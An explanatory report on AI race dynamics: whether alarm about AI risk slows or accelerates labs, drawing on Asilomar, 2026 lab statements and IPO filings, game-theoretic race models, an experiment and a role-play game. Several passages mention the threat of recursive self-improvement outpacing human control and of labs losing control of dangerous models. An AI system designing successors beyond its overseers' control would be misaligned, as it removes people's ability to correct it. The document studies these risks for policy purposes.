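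Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how bad it would be for a rival to win. An American official who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction sees almost no value in coming second, and warnings about AI risk alone will not persuade him to slow down. Grace lists whether coming second means "a small loss or major disaster" among the things that matter, along with how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one party's precautions protect the others, and how rivals respond.

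Grace also separates the players' interests from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. She thinks that calling AI an arms race strengthens their case for pursuing those interests, and that everyone else should be wary of letting them decide. She proposes ordinary remedies: developers can talk to each other, make commitments, check whether others keep them, and lobby governments for rules and treaties.

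### When cooperation is rational

People often describe the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield asked how labs might escape it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that a company has more reason to cooperate on safety when:

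- it trusts the others to cooperate
- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates
- it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate
- it suffers badly if nobody cooperates.

Alarm mostly affects how much labs expect to lose from an all-out race. If every lab becomes convinced that such a race would end in a bad enough catastrophe, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather be the only careful lab than join the race. But a lab that believes this might still expect its rivals to race, and it would then have to consider what its own caution would achieve.

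Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore put much of their effort into the other conditions. They suggested correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared safety problems, opening AI development to more outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Correcting false beliefs matters because they can make restraint look foolish, as a wrong estimate of Soviet forces did during the missile gap.

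### Asilomar

Biologists once did roughly what supporters of the restraint view hope AI developers will do. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a gene-splicing method simple enough for many other laboratories to copy.

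In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The signatories could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, other researchers complied.

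About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, and many also needed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Lawyers told the scientists they could be liable for accidents, which seems to have focused the discussion. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared.

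Asilomar is good evidence that shared worry can stop competitive people from doing work they want to do. The biologists were racing for prizes and priority, and they had no proof of danger. Asilomar also counts against the idea that a public warning must make research secret, because Berg's letter appeared in leading journals and the work stayed public.

The circumstances were unusually favorable, though. Only a small community of researchers could do these experiments, and many of them knew each other. Most depended on public grants, so the agency that wrote the guidelines could enforce them by withholding money. There was also hardly any industry yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, in April 1976, more than a year after the conference. But commerce was not far off, since Stanford had applied for a patent on the gene-splicing method in November 1974,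 during the moratorium. Berg himself wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this approach.

Homeland Security News Wire makes the same contrast with AI, which it describes as in the middle of a gold rush. Commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may manage to. The biologists' moratorium lasted about seven months, while the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models lag closed ones by only about four months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A lab that stopped alone for as long as the biologists did could also fall behind models that anyone can download for free.

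In one respect, an agreement should be easier to reach in AI than it was in genetic engineering. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas dozens of laboratories could splice genes in 1974. The obstacle is that each company would lose out if it kept an agreement that another broke.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

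They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They were particularly worried that automated AI development might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, only the option of one with a third party's support. They also acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Some wanted more than the statement asked for. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race",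 according to Axios.

Supporters of the restraint view can fairly point out that the signatories included rivals for the same customers and staff, who agreed in public about a common danger. Tools for verifying a slowdown would also supply the trust that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield considered necessary. On the competition-first view, one can reply that signing committed no lab to do anything. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so this was not simply a revolt by worried employees against their bosses.

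Both readings are reasonable. A statement like this is weak evidence that concern slows development now, and somewhat better evidence that a slowdown would meet less resistance inside the labs than outsiders might expect. But a lab that publicly says it can't slow down alone has also given itself an excuse for not doing so.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote, as quoted by TheWrap. He proposed three steps, each requiring cooperation from more people than the last.

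The first step was to admit outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

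Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The Times of Israel quotes his argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little. If he's right, a modest limit would improve safety without losing the lead, which answers people who fear a rival more than the technology. But that depends on how close the rival is, since a country a few months behind might consider even a small delay decisive.

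Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the idea within a day. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected to a coordinated slowdown.

The promises were uneven. The one step Anthropic took alone was admitting evaluators, which a lab can do without delaying the training of its next model. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objected that no company had named a forthcoming model it would delay. Anthropic has since answered that objection by postponing a training run. But by his second essay, in November, Amodei, the labs' best-known advocate of restraint, had concluded that "the only way to ensure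 universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as VandeHei and Allen report. He evidently doesn't expect concern alone to restrain every lab.

### What a new model is worth

Supporters of the competition-first view give more weight to the conditions attached to these promises than to the promises. Connor Martin, who helped run the US government's reviews of foreign investment before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, argues along these lines in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He allows that both may be sincere, but the likely market reaction still discourages them from doing so.

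Anthropic's share prospectus shows how strong that pull is. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a lab that skipped one generation would seemingly soon have little left to sell.

The 80% figure supports the claim that labs can't slow down alone, but it doesn't show that financial pressure would defeat a rule binding all of them. Customers move to a new model because it is available, and many would have kept paying for the old one if nobody had released anything better. The figure is therefore some evidence of what Anthropic would lose if it stopped releasing better models while others continued, but much weaker evidence of what it would lose if every lab stopped.

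Evidence on what happens to a lab that falls behind supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that the valuation investors hoped for fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.3 trillion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly blames the drop on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter, so model quality may not explain the whole drop.

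Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can leave easily, and just five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Morningstar estimates that the cost of a given amount of AI work at a given quality has dropped 97% since the end of 2024. A lab whose best model is a year old therefore competes with others that offer the same quality at a much lower price.

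The prospectus also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without them. This is weak evidence that concern slows the company, because Anthropic says only that it "could", and companies list almost every conceivable problem in the risk section of a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company is more definite about its plans. He concludes that it won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, which also worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

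### Bills, shares and governments

Computing contracts make it harder for developers to stop. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. That equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, or about six at the rate of the third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion. Contracts that are conditional or that Anthropic can cancel could bring the total to $807 billion. A company with these obligations needs its revenue to keep growing, and new models have been driving that growth.

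Anthropic could still afford a short delay. It held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, and its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Six weeks without a new model won't bankrupt the company, but it might not be able to afford a year without one if OpenAI kept going.

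Other companies need cash too. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of US GDP next year, so a decision that hurt a lab's business would probably affect the whole economy. Axios attributes about 40% of the stock market's value to enthusiasm for AI. A president who imposed a slowdown would have to justify the losses to people with pensions.

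Selling shares to the public may add less pressure at Anthropic than at most companies, because Anthropic has limited shareholders' usual power to replace managers who give up profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its seven founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and lets a trust with no financial stake choose most of the board. The company is also legally required to balance its shareholders' returns against the responsible development of AI. So investors can't simply order Anthropic to hurry. But they can sell their shares, and a low share price would make it harder to raise money for data centres.

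David Hsu, a Wharton professor, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. OpenAI postponed its own share offering in September, and Altman gave safety as the reason. The delay may show restraint, but other companies were also postponing offerings because of volatile markets.

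AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. If the essay caused the fall, investors thought a slowdown would be expensive, as the competition-first view would predict. They must also have thought a slowdown was possible, because they would have had no reason to sell if they expected the essay to change nothing.

Rivalry between states adds to the commercial pressure. President Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns in September, saying "whoever wins with AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times concluded in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the American labs' real motive was to keep their dominance of the market, since they were still accelerating their work on computing power and new models. If Chinese officials believe this, they will see an American proposal to limit the speed of AI development as a trick to keep China behind. American officials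 could be just as suspicious of Chinese interest in a slowdown.

Many experts agree that competition is dangerous, but not all seem to regard it as unstoppable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years, in three rounds so that they could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) at 16.6% if everyone carried on as usual, and below 10% with practical countermeasures. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but they count against the idea that nothing can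 be done about a race.

### What each view predicts

All three views are consistent with worried executives, calls for regulation and fierce competition, so evidence of any of these does little to show which view is right. Comparing their predictions on particular points is more useful, because those predictions differ.

| Point | Backfire view | Restraint view | Competition-first view |
|---|---|---|---|
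| Founding of labs | Fear created labs that would not otherwise exist, and the field sped up | Worried founders made their labs more careful without adding much speed | Investors would have paid for a similar number of labs at about the same time |
| Secrecy | Labs disclose less as alarm grows | Worried labs disclose more about dangers and accidents than other labs do | Labs hide what is valuable and disclose what the law or customers demand |
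| State and military control | Officials take more control after warnings, and cite them | Concern leads to civilian safety rules and limits on military use | Control follows useful capabilities and foreign rivalry, with or without warnings |
| Training and release | Worried labs hurry to stay ahead of reckless ones | Labs accept delays that cost them customers or money | Labs delay only when it is cheap or when everyone must |
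| Public pressure | Politicians turn public fear into a reason to beat China | Politicians pass binding limits, and labs obey them | Politicians weaken or drop limits that threaten growth or the national lead |

The restraint and backfire views can both be right about different effects. A founder's fear might have led to an extra lab in 2021 and slowed that lab's releases in 2026. The restraint view would then be right about the company, and the backfire view about the industry. Judging the overall effect would require deciding whether one lab's greater care makes up for faster development across the industry.

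Some outcomes help more than others in deciding among the three views. A voluntary promise, like the one the labs signed at the White House in September, fits all three because they can break it with little consequence. A binding law that the labs had supported would be harder to explain under the competition-first view, unless it mainly hurt smaller rivals. A lab that is comfortably ahead loses little by delaying a model a few weeks, so its caution is weak evidence. But if a lab delayed a model it considered dangerous while customers were leaving for a competitor, money alone would not explain the decision.

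## What models and experiments on races show

Researchers have used mathematical models, experiments with paid volunteers and role-playing games to study how developers of a dangerous technology behave when they have a rival. Nobody could predict a particular company's behaviour from this work, but it helps show when fear leads to caution rather than haste.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two labs are developing the same dangerous technology. Each can either race or hold, which means keeping to a careful pace. A lab values winning at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's win at b, which is between 0 and 1. If both hold, there is no disaster. If at least one races, a disaster happens with probability r. A lab that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, and labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

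If the rival holds and the lab does too, the lab has an even chance of winning, which is worth (1 + b)/2. If the lab races instead, it gets 1 − r. Holding is therefore better when r > (1 − b)/2. For b = 0.4 the threshold is 0.3, so a lab that puts the risk at 20% will race and one that puts it at 50% will hold.

Now suppose the rival races. Holding is worth (1 − r)b and racing is worth (1 − r)(1 + b)/2. The lab faces the same chance of disaster, r, either way, so the factor 1 − r cancels. Racing is better whenever r and b are both less than 1, because it gives the lab a chance to win.

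| What the two labs do (b = 0.4) | Value to the first lab if r = 20% | Value to the first lab if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| First lab races, rival holds | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| First lab holds, rival races | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Both race | 0.56 | 0.35 |

At a 20% risk, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 0.56 instead of the 0.70 they would get if both held back. At 50%, each lab does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and racing are both stable.

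*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more elaborate model in which the shared risk also cancels out. Economists usually expect competitors to delay an investment when the outcome is very uncertain and a mistake would be expensive. In this model, the fear of being beaten determines whether they wait, because a catastrophe that hits everyone lowers every player's payoff and so drops out of the comparison.

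That conclusion assumes the lab is sure that its rival will race. If it is unsure, fear of the technology still matters. With r at 50% and b at 0.4, a lab should hold if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that its rival will hold. With r at 90%, a 5% chance is enough. Dislike of the rival has the opposite effect. With r at 50% and b at 0.1, the lab needs to be 82% confident that its rival will hold.

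The rival may also respond to what the lab does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and objects, among other things, that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In the example, if the rival copies the lab, the lab is choosing between both holding and both racing, and both holding is better for any r above zero.

A second racer might also add to the danger, as in Grace's story of the crowd on thin ice. Let r1 be the risk with one racer and r2 the risk with two. If the rival races, holding is better when (1 − r1)b > (1 − r2)(1 + b)/2. With b = 0.4 and r1 = 0.3, r2 must exceed 0.6, so the lab should hold only if joining the race would more than double the risk.

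Fear of the technology raises the perceived risk (r) and favours holding back, while fear of the rival lowers the value of coming second (b) and favours racing. A campaigner can therefore slow or speed up a race, depending on which fear the audience takes away. If an official sees no value in coming second (b = 0) and the rival is holding back, the official would race at any risk up to 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

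Warnings about how bad a disaster would be can also raise b, which measures how a lab values its rival's win on a scale from disaster (0) to its own victory (1). Suppose a lab gives winning 10 points, the rival's win 0 and a disaster −10, so its b is 0.5. If it comes to think of the disaster as −90, its b rises to 0.9, although it likes the rival no better than before. With r1 at 0.3, it would then stay out of a race if joining raised the risk to just 34%. The argument for restraint is therefore stronger than the simple version of the example suggests, but only if the warning doesn't also make the rival's victory look worse.

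### Racing to the precipice

Real labs can choose how careful to be, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

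A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, and 1 − e equals b in the example. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much a team gains by dropping precautions. If µ is 1, dropping all of them raises the team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 2, dropping all of them raises the score only half as much as that increase in capability would.

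Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a team with the same safety level, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and if µ is at least as large as en, every team is fully safe.

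If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team's equilibrium safety level is c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of a safe win's value that a team loses when its rival wins instead. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. When the gap is small, this level is close to zero, so the leader takes almost no precautions.

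Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
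| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity and a smaller µ both make a disaster more likely. So do extra teams, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is lower with five teams (1.3%) than with two (3%), because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their AI is, and they still skimp on safety. This counts against a simple version of the restraint view, in which labs would be careful if they understood the risk. The model also allows for two of the ways alarm could backfire. A founder who starts a lab out of fear adds a team, and a warning about what a hostile power would do with AI raises enmity.

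But these effects can offset each other. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', the risk depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so adding a third team doesn't raise the risk if enmity falls by a third. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They also favour mergers, which reduce the number of teams.

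The model can't show whether a worried founder does more good than harm, because all its teams have the same preferences. In reality, the founder of a third lab might be much more careful than the other two, or might push them to be more careful. The winner also takes everything in this model, and there is only one chance of disaster, but a company whose main worry is next quarter's sales can lose this year and still compete in the next.

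### What labs know about each other

Surprisingly, a disaster is least likely in the model when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. At full enmity, a disaster is at least as likely when teams know everyone's capability as when they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their progress secret when enmity is high, but they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

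Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that the result depends on an assumption about luck. In the earlier model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. They instead assume that the leader in a race between two states wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. Each side has an even chance regardless of its score when m is zero, and the leader always wins when m is infinite, as in the earlier model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

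Learning about a rival's capabilities can then make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states discover that they are far apart, the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little reason to gamble. If they discover that they are close, they may cut safety drastically to get ahead. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when it is below.

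The switch happens because luck affects the two cases differently. With public knowledge, most of the danger comes from closely matched states, which quickly become more careful once luck matters more, because cutting corners no longer decides which of them wins. With private knowledge, most of it comes from weak states that don't know how far behind they are. They respond much less to a change in m, so they keep taking risks.

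Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also model a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Each state then bears only part of the risk it creates, so both take fewer precautions. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is full, and the winner and loser contribute equally to safety, the equilibrium level of safety falls by half (unless it was above the maximum to begin with). This version seems closer to AI than the original, since a lab that is behind can still lose control of a dangerous model.

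They illustrate the theory with historical examples. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without provoking rivals into a race. In contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were slightly behind. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, then gave it priority, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. They also argue that the American missile build-up of the late 1950s might not have happened if both sides' capabilities had been public.

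The missile gap fits the model less well than the paper implies. Players in the model are uncertain about their rivals but know the true range of possibilities, whereas the US Air Force was confident in a wrong estimate of Soviet missile strength. Its mistake is a good argument for better information, but it isn't evidence for the model's particular mechanism.

The same problem affects their atomic bomb example. Early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager attribute physicists' later silence about fission to rising decisiveness as a bomb began to look achievable, but the war would have made physicists secretive anyway.

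Applying the theory to AI would require an estimate of m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say is hard to measure. They suggest looking at how confident developers are that effort will produce progress. By that standard, a lab that can forecast how much better its next model will be is in a fairly decisive race. But if free models catch up within about four months, a small lead may not decide very much. The labs could be on either side of the threshold.

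Both models are about knowledge of capabilities, so neither is a reason to hide safety methods or accidents. A lab could tell its rivals how to prevent a failure without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

### An experiment with paid players

People may not behave as these models assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338. They paired the players, each of whom represented a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest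 won 100 points, worth £2.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the treatment group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would have earned 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would have averaged about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

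Players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the 90% group, compared with 56% in the 60% group and 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). They had also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race, but it did not.

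The 10% group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes that telling developers about a higher risk will make them more careful. However, a reckless winner in the experiment lost his own money without harming his opponent, so the players had no shared catastrophe to avoid.

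After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.3. In the fullest ones, it multiplied the odds by 1.8 or 1.9 for players who had just played Safe. But the type of analysis planned beforehand gives only 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

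The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one of the full regressions, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the increase is 27% and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that averages over the players' previous choices, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The claim may be right, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

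If the pattern of copying is real, it supports the argument that one side's racing provokes the other to race, and it would also mean that one side's restraint can encourage the other's. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment doesn't establish how much competition itself adds to recklessness, because every player had a rival. Measuring that would have required a comparison group that made the same choices alone.

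### Intelligence Rising

People with more knowledge of AI have played Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions that it invents and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The teams race to build an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that deploys one must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

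No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that option in almost every game. The players knew about the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI more than most people, and another four were for AI companies.

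Players acting for companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research. This is some evidence that concern isn't enough to restrain people in a race. But concern did affect the games. In almost all of them at least one team championed safety, and teams that paused development before reaching human-level AI often got better endings. The facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

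Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. Teams hacked each other to steal models and research secrets so often that a lab's secrecy might not have kept a rival from learning what it had. A theft near the end could suddenly put two sides level, which is the most dangerous position in the public-information version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

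In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader instead of speeding up, sometimes using military force to stop it from deploying its AI. This made the facilitators worry more about war, and they now consider it critical for states to agree in advance that whoever wins will respect the others' autonomy. Such an agreement would raise b in the worked example by making a rival's victory less frightening, even if nobody changed their mind about the technology.

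Governments also tried to nationalise companies or enter partnerships with them, usually late in the game, which offers some support for the claim that races lead to state control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard this as an advantage in some respects, because a government in control of its companies could coordinate them more easily. They recommend that real governments prepare for the possibility.

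The main weakness of the study is that the same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied heavily on memory. They also built some of the findings into the rules. They meant companies to race ahead unless governments intervened, and they made AI progress faster than they expected in reality so that players would see how quickly things could change.

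### From players to companies

Executives at AI companies might be more or less careful than the players in these experiments. A volunteer who stands to lose £2 has little reason to be careful, while an executive could lose a company. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so an executive might also be more reckless than someone gambling with his own money. The people who run frontier labs also chose that work, so they may be unusually competitive, unusually worried about AI, or both.

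Companies also contain people who disagree. In the experiment one person decided, so nobody could resign in protest, leak a document or refuse to do the work. Teams in Intelligence Rising could argue among themselves, but the players didn't need to keep their staff or face customers the next day. Games also end, while a company that breaks a promise has to deal with the same rivals and regulators afterwards, and a court may enforce its contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic did postpone some training in 2026, a kind of caution that the final turns of the games gave no reason to expect.

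Players in the experiment also knew the exact odds of a setback. Nobody knows the equivalent odds for a frontier model, and a lab that wants to release one has a motive to underestimate them. Public warnings are largely an attempt to change that estimate. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would give some players a warning about the technology, some a warning about their rival and some no warning, and then let them race towards a disaster that would harm everyone.

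## Whether fear of AI created the competing labs

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an extra team usually makes a race more dangerous. Critics say that people who feared AI created the extra teams, because founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the danger seriously before they started building. The founders' emails and testimony provide a good deal of evidence about their reasons, but any estimate of how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of these founders is an inference.

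### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

Few investors cared about AI then, and DeepMind got its first money through people who feared it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three founders had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4 million. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) lists Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn among the other early backers. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has long funded work on AI risk. Musk invested after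 Hassabis told him over lunch that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he wanted to be closer to the technology, so a warning about AI brought money to the people building it.

Fear probably wasn't why DeepMind's founders wanted to build AI. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a games designer and a neuroscientist, and understanding intelligence was his life's ambition. Metz and colleagues write that the founders thought they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks, but this sounds more like a justification for the work than their original reason for doing it. Without Yudkowsky's introduction they would probably have found another investor, though perhaps not for a year or two.

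By late 2012, money for AI research was no longer scarce. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto had trained a neural network to recognise objects with surprising accuracy, and they auctioned themselves to technology companies. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft dropped out later, and Google beat the Chinese company Baidu with a bid of $44 million. Large companies were already competing for AI researchers three years before OpenAI existed, and nobody has suggested that Microsoft or Baidu did so because they feared a catastrophe.

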